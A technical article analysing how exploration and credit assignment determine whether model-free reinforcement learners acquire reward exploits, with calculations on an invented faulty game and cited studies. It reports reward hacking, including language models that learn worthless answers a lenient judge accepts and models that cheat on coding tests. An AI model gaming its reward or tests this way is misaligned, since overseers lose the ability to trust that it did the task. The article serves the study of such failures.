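# How exploration and credit assignment limit the exploits a model-free learner can acquire

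## What it means to learn an exploit without modelling it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. The agent acts in an environment, such as a game or a simulated warehouse, and receives a reward, which is a number that scores what has happened. Engineers choose the reward to represent something they want done, but the match is rarely perfect. An agent can therefore learn an exploit, which is behaviour that earns reward in a way its designers did not intend.

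Many exploits depend on a fact that an agent would have to know to plan them, such as a bug in the scoring software. A learner can still acquire such an exploit without knowing the fact, because training strengthens whatever behaviour came before the reward. This happens only if the learner stumbles on the exploit and training connects the reward with the actions that produced it.

### Policies, episodes and returns

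The running example is an invented video game. The agent has a controller with four buttons and receives only the picture on the screen from the game. Because of a fault in the scoring program, opening a game with one particular sequence of button presses adds a bonus to the score. Nothing on the screen reveals this. Real games contain similar faults. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2019) mentions a bug in some versions of Super Mario that allows specific sequences of actions to make the game execute arbitrary code. The paper calls the example half-real because the bug exists but the agent that uses it to raise its score is hypothetical.

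*Embedded Agency* (2019), an article on building learning agents for the physical world, opens with a player in much the same position. Alexei observes a game only through the screen and acts on it only through the controller, so the boundary between player and game is clean. The scoring fault breaks that boundary because the presses affect the score through a path that does not appear on the screen. This is an outside dependency, a causal link from the agent's actions to its reward through something the agent does not represent.

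An episode is one complete run of the game. The return is the total reward of an episode, with later rewards counting for less if the algorithm discounts them. The policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. It is usually a neural network that turns a screen image into four probabilities, one for each button, and the agent picks a button at random according to them.

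Most algorithms also keep a value estimate, a forecast of the return still to come if the agent carries on with its present policy. It forecasts how many points will follow, and contains no account of what will happen in the game or why. OpenAI's *Part 1*, the first part of the AI company's introduction to the subject, defines the advantage of an action as a difference between two such values:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

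Here Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a in situation s and then follows its policy, and V(s) is the expected return if it follows its policy from s onward. A positive advantage means the action turned out better than the policy's average in that situation.

### The policy-gradient update

The most direct way to improve a policy is to shift the network's parameters, written θ, in the direction that raises the expected return J. OpenAI's *Vanilla Policy Gradient* documents the basic algorithm, which estimates that direction as follows:

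∇J(θ) = E[ Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) · A(sₜ, aₜ) ]

π is the policy, E is an average over episodes played with it, and the sum is over the steps t of an episode. For each action the agent took, the update raises the log-probability of taking it again in the same situation in proportion to the advantage, or lowers it if the advantage is negative.

This formula has no terms for the environment because they drop out in the derivation. The probability of an episode is the product of the policy's probabilities for the actions and the environment's probabilities for its responses. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum, and differentiating with respect to θ removes the environment's terms because only the policy's terms depend on θ. The learner therefore needs the actions it took, their probabilities and the reward that followed, but not a model of how the game works. The formula also leaves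 out how the reward was produced, so a hundred points for defeating an enemy and a hundred points from a faulty scoring program enter it as the same number.

Suppose that the faulty sequence is three presses long and that an untrained policy gives each of four buttons a probability of 25%. Sooner or later, an episode opens with the right presses by luck. The bonus raises the score well above the value estimate, so each of the three presses gets a large positive advantage. If the policy stores a separate preference for each button on each screen, and the learning rate times the advantage is 1, a single update raises the probability of each correct press from 25% to about 48%. The probability of the whole sequence rises from 1 in 64 to roughly 1 in 9. Practical step sizes are much smaller, but the probabilities still rise each time the bonus recurs.

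The update also credits an action for many later rewards that it did nothing to cause. OpenAI's *Extra Material* proves that crediting an action for earlier rewards contributes nothing on average, so algorithms can leave those out, but they keep the later ones. The accidental credits don't cancel within a single episode, but they do over many episodes, which is why the method works.

### A chess player whose computer is no part of its world

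A thought experiment from debates about AI safety seems to suggest the opposite. Suppose reinforcement learning has produced a strong chess player. It looks many moves ahead, but only to win an abstract game of pieces and squares, which doesn't include the computer it runs on. Some pattern of activity in its network might hack that computer, but the agent's goal gives it no reason to produce that pattern.

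The agent may well have no goal concerning computers, but training could still select behaviour that works by affecting the computer. Suppose that a rare sequence of legal moves made the opposing program crash, and that the software recorded the crash as a win. The update would raise the probability of those moves, just as it would for a brilliant sacrifice, and the agent would play them without having acquired any such goal.

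*Utility ≠ Reward* distinguishes being optimised from optimising. Natural selection optimised human beings for replication, yet most people do not care about replication in itself. Everitt and Hutter make a related distinction with causal diagrams. For some agents they draw two, one of reality and one of the agent's belief, meaning the model it uses to choose its actions. If no path in the belief diagram leads through the reward mechanism to the reward, a planning agent has no incentive to tamper with the mechanism. A policy-gradient learner does not use such a model to choose its actions, and it updates on reward that arrives by any path in reality.

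Something close to the crashing chess moves has happened. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes from researchers who breed programs by variation and selection, describes a 1997 student tournament in five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an unlimited board. One entry was an evolved neural network whose output format allowed it to name squares at enormous distances. These moves won many games because the opposing programs enlarged their stored boards to include the distant square, ran out of memory and forfeited. The network's input represented the board and included nothing about its opponents' memory. The collection also describes how Adrian Thompson evolved a circuit on a reconfigurable chip to tell two signals apart. When Thompson disabled elements with no connection to the main circuit, performance fell, apparently because the design relied on subtle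 electromagnetic coupling, which the circuit had no model of.

A video-game case is even closer to the running example. In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) trained networks to play Atari games from screen images and score alone. They used an evolution strategy, which adds random noise to a network's parameters, plays an episode with each variant and moves the parameters towards those of the best scorers. In the game Qbert, one network finished the first level and then hopped about in a seemingly random manner. The game failed to advance, the platforms blinked, and the score climbed to nearly a million. The researchers did not know why. The final policy from that training run averaged 263,242 points, against about 16,700 and 5,100 for the other two runs. Its behaviour looks more like a brittle routine than an understanding of the fault, because 22 of its 30 evaluation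 episodes, played with the same weights from different starting conditions, ended in a low score.

All three cases involve evolutionary methods, which judge a candidate by its overall score. They show that selection can produce a system that exploits a fault without representing it. A policy-gradient learner has to distribute credit over individual actions, so these cases don't show how readily it would find the same exploits.

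### Sampling and credit

An exploit's reward can reinforce it only if two conditions hold. The learner must carry out the exploit during training (the sampling condition), and training must assign enough of the resulting reward to the actions that caused it (the credit condition). Assigning reward to the actions that caused it is called credit assignment.

The sampling condition follows from how a learner estimates the average in the update formula. In the exact average, the exploit's term is weighted by its occurrence probability, p, which is the chance that the current policy carries out the whole exploit in one episode. But no learner computes the exact average. It estimates the average from the episodes it has played, and if none of them contains the exploit, the exploit doesn't affect the estimate. A bonus of a billion points that no episode collected has the same effect on the parameters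 as a bonus of zero. The probability p also changes during training. The basic algorithm explores only by drawing actions from its latest policy, and OpenAI notes that this policy typically becomes less random as training goes on, so it can settle into a local optimum. Exploration, which means trying actions other than those the learner rates best, thus tends to shrink as the learner becomes good at the ordinary game.

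To learn an exploit, a model-free learner must both perform it and credit the resulting reward to the actions that produced it. If the agent happens to make the right presses in its twelfth episode, but the scoring program adds the bonus only after the learner has finished processing that episode, none of those presses becomes more probable. Even perfect credit assignment cannot teach the learner an exploit until it occurs, because there is no reward from it to trace. When both conditions are met once, that single episode may change the agent's behaviour only slightly.

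In a neural network, an update made for one situation also changes behaviour in similar ones, so a policy can drift towards an exploit before ever completing it, perhaps because the exploit's first presses are useful in the ordinary game. This drift raises p, but the exploit must still occur before its own reward can reinforce it.

Superhuman chess and Go programs have shown no sign of shutting down other software to gain computing power. They may have no motive to do so. It may also be that, because they can only output legal moves, no sequence of moves would shut down other software, or none that they ever played in training. We can't tell which explanation is right by observing that the programs behave well.

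### Two senses of "without a model"

The term "model-free" can describe a system's algorithm or its knowledge. The first use is standard. OpenAI's *Part 2* defines a model as a function that predicts state transitions and rewards, and model-based methods use one, for example to plan ahead. A model-free learner adjusts a policy or value estimates from the rewards it experiences, without learning to predict how its surroundings respond and planning with those predictions. When the term describes knowledge, it means that nothing in the trained network represents the dependency on which the exploit relies.

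A model-free algorithm can train a network that plans. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that had learned Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, through 250 million steps of model-free training. Using simple classifiers trained on the network's internal activity, they could predict which direction the agent would later push a box from a given square. When they altered these internal plans, the agent's behaviour changed accordingly. The term "model-free" therefore describes the training algorithm, and we can infer little from it about what the network had learned about boxes.

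Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that any agent that achieves a sufficiently wide range of multi-step goals, with a bounded failure rate, must have a predictive model of its environment encoded in its policy. Their proof includes a procedure for recovering the environment's transition probabilities from the agent's choices between alternative goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result, including to less general agents.

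None of this implies that the network models the scoring fault. The original theorem concerns agents that are competent at many goals, whereas the agent in the running example pursues one score in one game. The theorem also allows large relative errors for rare events. For a transition with true probability P, and an agent that performs as well as possible on goals of up to n steps, the permitted error is √(2P(1−P)/(n−1)). With P at one in a thousand and n at 51, that is about 0.006, six times the probability itself, so a model that treated the transition as impossible would still be within the bound. Richens and colleagues likewise conclude that there can be low-probability transitions the agent need not learn. They also proved that competence at purely immediate goals does not imply a world model. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) makes the more general point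 that a world model need not capture every aspect of the environment. A network can plan expertly over everything on the screen without modelling the program that adds up the points.

The opposite combination is also possible. A language model trained on descriptions of the exploit can then undergo reinforcement learning with a model-free algorithm, in which case only the algorithm is model-free.

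Once the learner has collected the bonus often enough, its value estimates will predict a higher score after the right presses. These estimates are a kind of knowledge that the presses raise the score, but they contain nothing about the scoring program. Because they form only after the exploit has begun to raise the score, they cannot explain how the learner found it.

### The quantities in the running example

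Five quantities determine how hard the fault in the invented game is to learn:

- k, the number of presses in the faulty sequence, which must be the first k presses of the episode and in the right order;
- B, the size of the bonus;
- d, the delay, in steps, between the last of those presses and the arrival of the bonus;
- σ, the noise, meaning how widely the ordinary return varies from one episode to the next;
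- N, the training budget, which is 100 million episodes.

The sequence length k controls the probability p that the sequence occurs, and N sets how many chances the learner gets. The bonus, the delay and the noise affect credit assignment because they determine how clearly the extra points stand out and how many actions that didn't produce those points also get credit for them. In this example, the picture changes after every press, so a policy that responds only to the current screen can still learn a different button for each position in the sequence.

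The budget also gives a definite meaning to "too hard". An exploit is practically unlearnable if it needs more episodes than the run will contain, here 100 million, even though unlimited training would find it. Classical convergence theorems guarantee that some algorithms eventually reach the best policy for the reward as implemented, including its fault, but only if the learner keeps trying every action in every situation forever, which no real training run can do.

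## How rare an exploit can be and still be tried

With a budget of 100 million episodes, the agent in the running example has 100 million chances to open the game with the faulty sequence by luck. Whether that is enough depends on the occurrence probability p and on whether p stays constant while the agent learns the ordinary game.

### The wait for a first occurrence

If p is constant, the chance that one episode passes without the exploit is 1 − p, and the chance that N independent episodes all do so is (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one occurrence is therefore

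1 − (1 − p)^N

For small p this is almost exactly 1 − e^(−pN), where pN is the expected number of occurrences. The probability reaches one half after (ln 2)/p episodes, or about 0.69/p, and 95% after (ln 20)/p episodes, or about 3/p.

Under the untrained policy, a sequence of k presses has p = 4^(−k). Each extra press makes the wait four times as long.

| Presses | One occurrence per | Even odds after | 95% odds after | Chance within 100 million episodes |
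|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.05 million episodes | 727,000 | 3.1 million | nearly 100% |
| 12 | 16.8 million | 11.6 million | 50 million | 99.7% |
| 13 | 67 million | 47 million | 201 million | 77% |
| 14 | 268 million | 186 million | 804 million | 31% |
| 15 | 1.07 billion | 744 million | 3.2 billion | 9% |
| 20 | 1.1 trillion | 762 billion | 3.3 trillion | 0.009% |

With this budget, the learner can expect to try a specific sequence of up to about 13 presses. A sequence of 12 will almost certainly come up, while one of 15 probably won't. A budget a hundred times larger would add only about 3.3 presses, since 4^3.3 is roughly 100.

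Other features of the game also affect how long a sequence can be and still be tried. With 18 buttons instead of four, the same budget reaches only about six presses. If the sequence worked at any point in a 1,000-press episode, rather than only at the start, each episode would offer nearly 1,000 chances to try it. In the four-button game, that would allow a sequence about five presses longer. An exploit that many different sequences can trigger is also more likely to be tried, because each episode offers more chances to hit one of them.

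Identical runs can take very different amounts of time to first try an exploit. If each episode has a small probability p of trying it, one run in twenty will try it within about 0.05/p episodes, while another one in twenty still won't have tried it after 3/p, nearly sixty times as long. A single run that never tried an exploit is therefore weak evidence that the next run won't.

### How the chance falls during training

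In practice p rarely stays constant, because the policy becomes less random as it learns the ordinary game. Since p is a product of k probabilities, small changes in them compound. If the chance of each correct press in a ten-press sequence drops from 25% to 20%, p falls about ninefold, to one in 9.8 million.

The probability can also rise. If ordinary play happened to favour all ten presses, at 50% each, the sequence would come up about once in a thousand episodes. But there is no reason to expect good play to favour those presses. Once the policy has settled on one button for each screen, it opens every episode in the same way. If its choices are unrelated to the fault, there is about a one-in-a-million chance that this opening is the faulty sequence, and that is now the chance for the whole rest of the run, not for each episode.

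A numerical example shows how much this matters. The learner updates its policy after every 1,000 episodes. The probability p starts at one in a million and shrinks exponentially with a time constant of 200 updates, which means that it falls to 37% of its value every 200 updates. The expected number of occurrences over the whole run is then

1,000 × 10⁻⁶ × 200 = 0.2

That corresponds to an 18% chance that the exploit ever occurs. If p stayed constant, the full budget would contain 100 occurrences on average. A gradual change in behaviour is enough to make p decline this fast. For a ten-press sequence, the chance of each correct press only has to drop from 25% to 22.6% over the first 200 updates and keep shrinking at that rate. About 95% of the expected occurrences come in the first 600,000 episodes, so the remaining 99.4 million add little, and even an endless run would leave the chance at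 about 18%.

Some algorithms prevent this by keeping a minimum of randomness. An ε-greedy learner takes the action it rates best, except on a small fraction ε of steps, when it picks at random. With ε at 10% and four buttons, every button it doesn't favour keeps a probability of 2.5%, so an endless run would eventually find the exploit. But if the learner favours a wrong button at each of the ten presses, p is about 10⁻¹⁶, far lower than under the untrained policy.

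Moerland, Broekens and Jonker (2017), in *Efficient exploration with Double Uncertain Value Networks*, tested ε-greedy exploration on a task much like the faulty sequence. The agent moves along a chain of states with two actions in each. The correct action in each state is drawn at random beforehand, and the agent gets a positive reward only if it picks correctly at every step. With ε at 5%, the learner failed at every length they tried. This is less surprising given how rarely such an agent can reach the reward. On a ten-step chain, uniformly random actions succeed once in 1,024 episodes, but an ε-greedy agent with the same ε whose favoured action is wrong at five of the ten steps succeeds about once in 116 million.

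*Exploration by Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Tang and Agrawal, 2018) tests agents on a chain of N states. The agent starts next to the left end, which gives a distracting reward of 0.001, while the right end gives a reward of 1. Uniformly random movement takes an expected 2^(N−2) steps to reach the right end, which is 256 steps for ten states and about 280 trillion for fifty. A deep Q-network (DQN), a standard value-based learner, solved the ten-state chain but made no progress on the fifty-state chain. In a separate task, a car must escape from a valley and gets a reward only for succeeding. The states DQN visited in this task clustered in an ever smaller region as training went on, while Tang and Agrawal's own method, which is designed to explore, kept visiting a wide range.

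### The exact gradient on a long chain

Computing the exact average over all possible episodes, instead of sampling them, would not remove the difficulty, because the exploit's term is still multiplied by its probability, p. If the policy stores a separate preference for each button on each screen, the gradient for one correct press is p·B·(1 − 0.25), where B is the bonus. For an exploit that takes ten presses, this is about 0.0000007 times the bonus. The exact gradient pushes towards the exploit, but it shrinks fourfold with every extra press, and rewards from ordinary play can easily outweigh it.

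Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, proved a general result of this kind. Their chain has H + 2 states and four actions, of which only one leads forward, and the only reward is at the far end. Their result assumes that:

- the agent starts at the near end, and the discount factor is H/(H + 1);
- the policy's parameters are the action probabilities themselves, all strictly between 0 and 1;
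- the forward action has a probability below 1/4 in every state.

Under these conditions, the derivatives of the expected return V satisfy

‖∇ⁿV‖ ≤ (1/3)^(H/4) for every order n ≤ H/(40 ln 2H) − 1

The ordinary gradient (the first derivative, n = 1) is therefore close to zero, even though the policy is far from optimal. On a long chain, its expected return falls short of the best possible by at least about an eighth of the maximum. A method that looks for a point where the gradient vanishes would accept this policy, which almost never reaches the reward. Some optimisation methods use higher derivatives to escape such points, but here those are just as small.

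For the first derivative, the theorem's condition on n requires H to be at least 80 ln(2H), which means a chain of 562 steps or more. At that length the bound is already about 10⁻⁶⁷. The theorem as stated doesn't apply to a sequence of ten or twenty presses, but the direct calculation for the running example shows the same exponential decline.

Agarwal and colleagues point out that some systematic exploration methods can solve the chain with a number of samples that grows only polynomially. The difficulty the theorem describes is specific to methods that follow the policy gradient from a policy that rarely reaches the reward.

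### Convergence with unlimited training

The same paper contains a theorem that seems to support the opposite conclusion. Agarwal and colleagues studied softmax policies, which turn a stored preference for each action in each state into probabilities. They proved that if training follows the exact gradient with a small enough step size, and every state has some chance of being the starting state, the policy's value converges to the best possible value as the number of updates goes to infinity.

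The guarantee depends largely on the starting condition. In the running example, it would require some episodes to begin with nine of the ten correct presses already made. An untrained agent would complete the sequence in a quarter of those episodes and soon learn the last press. It would then learn the ninth from episodes that began one press earlier, and so on back to the start. The real game always begins at the first screen, so the guarantee doesn't cover it. Agarwal and colleagues left open whether convergence still holds in such cases.

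They also bounded the number of updates needed by a related algorithm that adjusts the probabilities directly. The bound grows with the square of the distribution mismatch coefficient. For each state, divide the share of time the best policy spends there by the chance that training starts there; the coefficient is the largest of these ratios. If the best policy visits a state in which training never starts, the coefficient is infinite, so the bound places no limit on the number of updates.

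The softmax theorem gives no rate of convergence, and convergence is conjectured to be exponentially slow in quantities such as the number of states. Softmax policies can quickly become almost deterministic, and the gradient of any such policy is close to zero, whether the policy is good or bad. A learner that is guaranteed to converge in the limit may therefore take impractically long to do so. An agent that keeps pressing buttons at random can produce a particular twenty-press sequence, but one expected occurrence takes as many episodes as 11,000 full training runs, so the sequence is practically unlearnable. An agent that samples its episodes and lets p shrink towards zero may never find the sequence, however long it trains.

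### Two cases from 2019

The rocks-and-diamonds world is a small grid in which an agent earns reward for pushing diamonds, but not rocks, into a goal area. In the version Everitt and Hutter drew, two squares act as switches for the reward. Standing on one of them changes the reward for each rock in the goal area from −1 to +1. The grid holds three rocks and one diamond, so the highest-scoring strategy is to flip that switch and push all the rocks and the diamond into the goal area.

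The switch lies five moves from the agent's starting square. An agent moving at random has a 1 in 1,024 chance of following a particular five-move route, but several routes lead there, and it can also wander onto the switch later in the episode. After that, every rock it pushes into the goal area earns a separate reward, and the agent already has reason to learn to push objects there. The waiting-time formula therefore predicts that it will discover the exploit early. *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, a 2019 post by Everitt, Kumar and Hutter, reports that a standard agent quickly found that tampering earned more reward in a version where the agent changes the rules by pushing words around the grid. They gave no episode count, and they had designed the world to make tampering easy. They wrote that tampering was beyond the abilities of the agents of the time in most environments.

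The wait was much longer in OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment. Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, used a model-free policy-gradient algorithm to train teams of hiders and seekers in a simulated arena with movable boxes and ramps. The reward depended almost entirely on whether the seekers could see a hider. After about 25 million episodes, the hiders were building shelters from boxes. After another 75 million, the seekers were using ramps to climb in, and 10 million episodes later the hiders had learned to drag the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them there.

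The researchers expected the progression to end there. But after 380 million episodes in total, the seekers learned to bring a box to a locked ramp, climb onto the box and ride it to the shelter. This "box surfing" worked because the simulator let an agent apply a force to itself even when it was not touching the ground, so an agent could grip the box beneath it and move with it. Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools* reports that the seekers discovered this after almost 390 million games and that the hiders learned to counter it, by locking every box beforehand, after 458 million. A run limited to 100 million episodes would have ended around when the seekers were learning to use ramps.

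These counts mark when a behaviour had become established, which is later than its first occurrence, so they are not waiting times for a fixed p. Box surfing also gained the seekers little while they could still use ramps in the ordinary way. And p was probably rising. A seeker moving at random would almost never bring a box to a ramp, climb up, step across and grip the box within one episode, but by then the seekers had practised several of these steps while learning the ordinary game.

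The size of the training run also mattered. With the default settings, the agents needed 132.3 million episodes to reach the stage at which hiders lock the ramps away. When Baker and colleagues cut the experience used for each update to a quarter or an eighth, the agents never reached that stage within the allotted number of episodes, though a longer run might have reached it.

### Measurements from 2026

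More recent experiments measure how often an exploit occurs before it becomes common. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, trained a small language model on mathematics problems while a second language model judged its answers. Some judges accept worthless answers, such as a lone opening brace or the words "Thought process:". Each response is one episode. Before training, only 19 of 174,760 responses, or about one in 9,200, matched any of 14 such patterns.

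A training run contained 76,800 responses, so the formula predicts about eight occurrences if the rate stays constant. In the run that the researchers checked, the model tried the exploits five times but did not learn them because they were too rare.

To get exploitation at all, the researchers first fine-tuned the model to produce the patterns more often. They then calculated each pattern's exposure, the expected number of rewarded exploit responses per update, from how often the model produces the pattern and how often the judge accepts it. Exploitation took hold in 12 of the 36 main runs, and in all 12 it began with the pattern that had the highest exposure. Each successful pattern had collected between 234 and 804 rewarded responses beforehand. The number of updates before exploitation took hold was roughly inversely proportional to exposure, as the waiting-time formula would suggest,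 but the wait was for several hundred rewarded responses rather than one.

The required number of occurrences will differ between tasks, and a larger bonus or learning rate should lower it. But if the faulty game also needed between 234 and 804 occurrences at a constant p, 100 million episodes would be enough for a sequence of only eight or nine presses, instead of 13.

Lyu and colleagues also observed p falling. In four runs, they planted two patterns, one that the model produced more often and another that the judge accepted more often. The more frequent pattern became established first in all four runs. In three of them, the pattern the judge accepted more often later replaced it. In the fourth, that pattern had already disappeared from the model's responses, and the first pattern remained until the run ended.

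The first signs of an exploit can also appear well before it takes over. In a coding experiment described in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), a model began to reason frequently about how to exploit the scoring around training step 103, but sustained exploitation began only around step 164.

How often a model cheats at the start of training doesn't alone determine when cheating takes over. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) recorded 325 training runs in which language models solved programming problems and could cheat on the tests. They defined onset as the first update at which at least half of the attempts were cheating. Some models that cheated more at the start reached onset later than others that cheated less, and repeated runs of the same set-up differed widely. The order of the problems and the learning rate also affected when onset came.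 More attempts per problem could make it come earlier, which Deng and colleagues attribute to a better chance of sampling a rare cheat. If a cheat appears in 1% of attempts, for instance, the chance of sampling it at least once is 15% with 16 attempts at a problem and 47% with 64.

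## How the reward reaches the actions that caused it

Once the agent has opened a game with the faulty sequence, it has an episode with an unusually high score and no indication of what raised it. How much of the extra reward is credited to the presses that caused it depends on how often the exploit recurs, how noisy the score is and how long the bonus takes to arrive.

### One lucky episode

Suppose the sequence is ten presses long, an episode lasts 1,000 presses, and the bonus arrives with the final score. Without discounting, the bonus adds the same amount to the advantage of all 1,000 presses, although only ten of them caused it.

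Garg, Tosatto and colleagues (2022), in *An Alternate Policy Gradient Estimator for Softmax Policies*, write out the update for a single choice. If the learner picks action A and receives reward R, the stored preference for each action a changes in proportion to

(R − b) · (1[a = A] − π(a))

Here b is an estimate of the average reward, and 1[a = A] is 1 for the chosen action and 0 for the others. If each of four buttons has a 25% chance of being pressed and R − b is one unit, the pressed button gains 0.75 and each of the others loses 0.25. The update is the same size for the tenth press of the sequence as for an idle press 500 steps later.

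Only repetition separates the correct presses from the idle one. Whenever the bonus recurs, the ten correct presses have recurred too, but the idle press is random each time. As long as the probabilities have barely changed, n occurrences add 0.75n to the preference for each correct press. The preference for an irrelevant button rises by 0.75 a quarter of the time and falls by 0.25 otherwise, so its average change is zero, with a typical deviation of 0.43√n. After one occurrence, the idle press has gained 0.75, the same as each correct press. After 100, each correct press has gained 75 units, while a typical irrelevant button has moved about four.

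### The number of occurrences needed

In that calculation only the bonus changed the return. In a real game the score also varies for ordinary reasons, by a typical amount σ. An episode with the exploit scores B points more on average, but B plus or minus σ in any particular case. Averaging over n occurrences shrinks the noise to σ/√n, and the bonus begins to stand out when this has fallen to the size of B:

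n ≈ (σ/B)²

*RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) uses the same shrinkage in its analysis of delayed rewards, together with Chebyshev's inequality. Under that inequality, the average of n samples misses the true mean by B or more with probability at most σ²/(nB²). At n = (σ/B)² this bound is 100%, so it guarantees nothing, and four times as many occurrences lower it to 25%. If the noise follows a bell curve, (σ/B)² occurrences already give an 84% chance that the average is above zero. So (σ/B)² is roughly the number of occurrences at which learning becomes possible, and a cautious learner would need several times more.

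Since the exploit occurs once in 1/p episodes, the number of episodes needed is about

N ≈ (σ/B)² / p

With a bonus of 1 and noise of 10, the learner needs 100 occurrences. Getting them takes 26 million episodes for nine presses and 105 million for ten, which is just over the budget. The longest sequence the learner can acquire within the budget therefore falls from 13 presses to nine.

A delay makes the bonus smaller by the time the update credits it to the presses. If the bonus arrives d steps after the last press and the algorithm discounts later rewards by a factor γ per step, the presses receive only γ^d · B. The formula becomes

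N ≈ (σ/B)² · γ^(−2d) / p

With a discount factor of 0.99 and a delay of 200 steps, 13% of the bonus remains, and the number of occurrences needed rises about 56-fold, to some 5,600. A sequence of seven presses then takes 91 million episodes. The table gives the longest sequence that fits into 100 million episodes at this discount factor.

| Noise divided by bonus | No delay | 100 steps | 200 steps | 500 steps |
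|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 presses | 11 | 10 | 6 |
| 10 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 2 |
| 100 | 6 | 5 | 3 | none |

Doubling the noise costs as much as one extra press. So does halving the bonus, or delaying it by another 69 steps.

These thresholds assume that p and the noise are constant. If p shrinks as the policy settles, enough occurrences may never accumulate. A good value estimate reduces the noise by removing the variation it can predict, but scores may vary more as the player improves. Discounting also shrinks the noise from later play. If all the noise arrived with the bonus, the delay would not change the ratio of bonus to noise.

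The thresholds also assume that the screen reflects the earlier presses. The learner can then compare right and wrong last presses among episodes in which every earlier press was right. It learns the last press first, which makes the whole sequence up to four times as likely. The press before it therefore takes about a quarter as long to learn, and so on back to the start, so learning all the presses takes only about a third longer than learning the last one. If the screen showed only how many presses had gone by, the learner would have to detect the effect of each press against the noise of all episodes, including the vast majority without the exploit. The number of episodes needed would grow with 1/p², and even without a delay the learner could acquire exploits of only about five presses.

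### A long flat stretch, then a sudden rise

The exploit's probability does not climb steadily while the occurrences accumulate. The simplest case treats the exploit as one choice, which the agent makes with probability p, and ignores the rewards of ordinary play. Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019), in *Ray Interference*, describe such a two-action softmax with a single preference θ:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ))

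When θ changes, p changes p(1 − p) times as fast. The expected bonus is pB, so its slope with respect to θ is B·p(1 − p), and an update with step size α changes θ by αB·p(1 − p). The resulting change in p is p(1 − p) times this:

dp/dt = αB · p²(1 − p)²

Here t counts updates made with the exact average. If each action has its own preference, both preferences move and p grows twice as fast. This follows because each preference grows at a rate equal to its action's probability times that action's advantage, a rule that *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* (Mei and Osband, 2026) derives.

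One factor of p is there because a rare exploit contributes little to the average. The other comes from the softmax, which turns a given change in preference into a tiny change in probability when p is near zero. While p is small, the solution is close to

p(t) = p₀ / (1 − αB·p₀·t)

where p₀ is the initial probability. The curve stays almost flat for about 1/(αB·p₀) updates and then shoots up. With p₀ at one in a million and αB equal to 1, the exploit needs about a million updates to become as likely as not. Halfway through, p is still only two in a million. It reaches 1% after about 999,900 updates and needs only some 108 more to reach 50%. For a sequence of ten presses, every success raises ten probabilities at once, which makes the initial growth about seven and a half times faster but leaves the shape of the curve as it is.

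A larger step size would shorten the flat stretch but also amplify the noise. Each occurrence raises θ by about αB, while the noise moves it by about ασ in either direction. Over the 1/(αB) occurrences that raise θ by one unit, the noise stays smaller than the signal only if αB is at most (B/σ)². At that limit, the flat stretch lasts (σ/B)²/p₀ updates, which is the same number as before if each update uses one episode.

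Engineers may also make each update much smaller than the noise requires. In Lyu and colleagues' experiments, exploits needed several hundred rewarded responses to take hold. A reward between 0 and 1 has a standard deviation of at most 0.5, so noise in the reward would account for only a few of those responses, and small updates are a more likely reason for the high number.

#### Competition from ordinary play

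Schaul and colleagues attribute the extra factor of p to on-policy training, in which the current policy generates its own data. In supervised learning, a teacher supplies the right answer however rarely the learner would give it, so the factor and the plateaus disappear. They also found that when a learner shares parameters between several tasks, progress on one can lower performance on the others, which then have to recover from a lower starting point. About 20% of their on-policy runs crossed a plateau on which performance rose by at most 0.00001 per unit of training time. The problem disappeared when a uniformly random policy collected the data. Learning to play the game normally could suppress an exploit in the same way if both rely on the same parts of the network.

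Competition between actions can slow learning even without shared parameters. Mei and Osband follow the exact gradient for a choice between three actions worth 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1, with initial probabilities of 1%, 5% and 94%. The policy first moves towards the second-best action, which starts out more probable than the best one, and needs over 7,000 updates to escape. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) compares this with a start that gives the best action 5% and the second-best 1%, from which the policy comes close to the optimum within 100 updates. If the best action is an exploit and the second-best is good ordinary play, the policy can keep playing the ordinary game for most of its training, even though each update is computed from the exploit's exact value. Noise may not move the policy away either, because Garg and colleagues show that near an almost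 deterministic policy, the update's variance vanishes along with its average.

Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, proved how bad this can get over many steps. They constructed a chain-like environment with at most three actions in each state. Training starts in every state equally often, the initial policy is uniform, and the learner follows the exact gradient, so neither rare sampling nor a bad start can explain the result. The number of updates needed to come within 0.07 of the best value, averaged over states, is nevertheless at least

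(c₁/η) · |S|^(2^(c₂/(1−γ)))

where η is the step size, |S| is the number of states, and c₁ and c₂ are constants. The delays compound along the chain: the time a key state needs is at least of the order of the time for the state two places earlier, raised to the power 1.5. If one state took 1,000 updates, the state two places further on would take about 32,000 and the one after that 5.6 million. The result concerns a specially built worst case. It requires the number of states to be at least a constant times (1 − γ)^(−6), which is a trillion times that constant at a discount factor of 0.99, so it yields no threshold for the faulty game.

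The slowness depends on the algorithm. Natural policy gradient, a variant that underlies several widely used methods, rescales the update to undo the flattening effect of the softmax. Li and colleagues contrast their result with earlier bounds for this variant, which do not depend on the number of states and grow only polynomially with the horizon. In the two-action case, each rescaled update raises θ by αB. If αB is 1, the probability of an exploit would rise from one in a million to 50% in 14 updates. But this again requires the exact average, because a learner that has not sampled the exploit has no signal from it to rescale.

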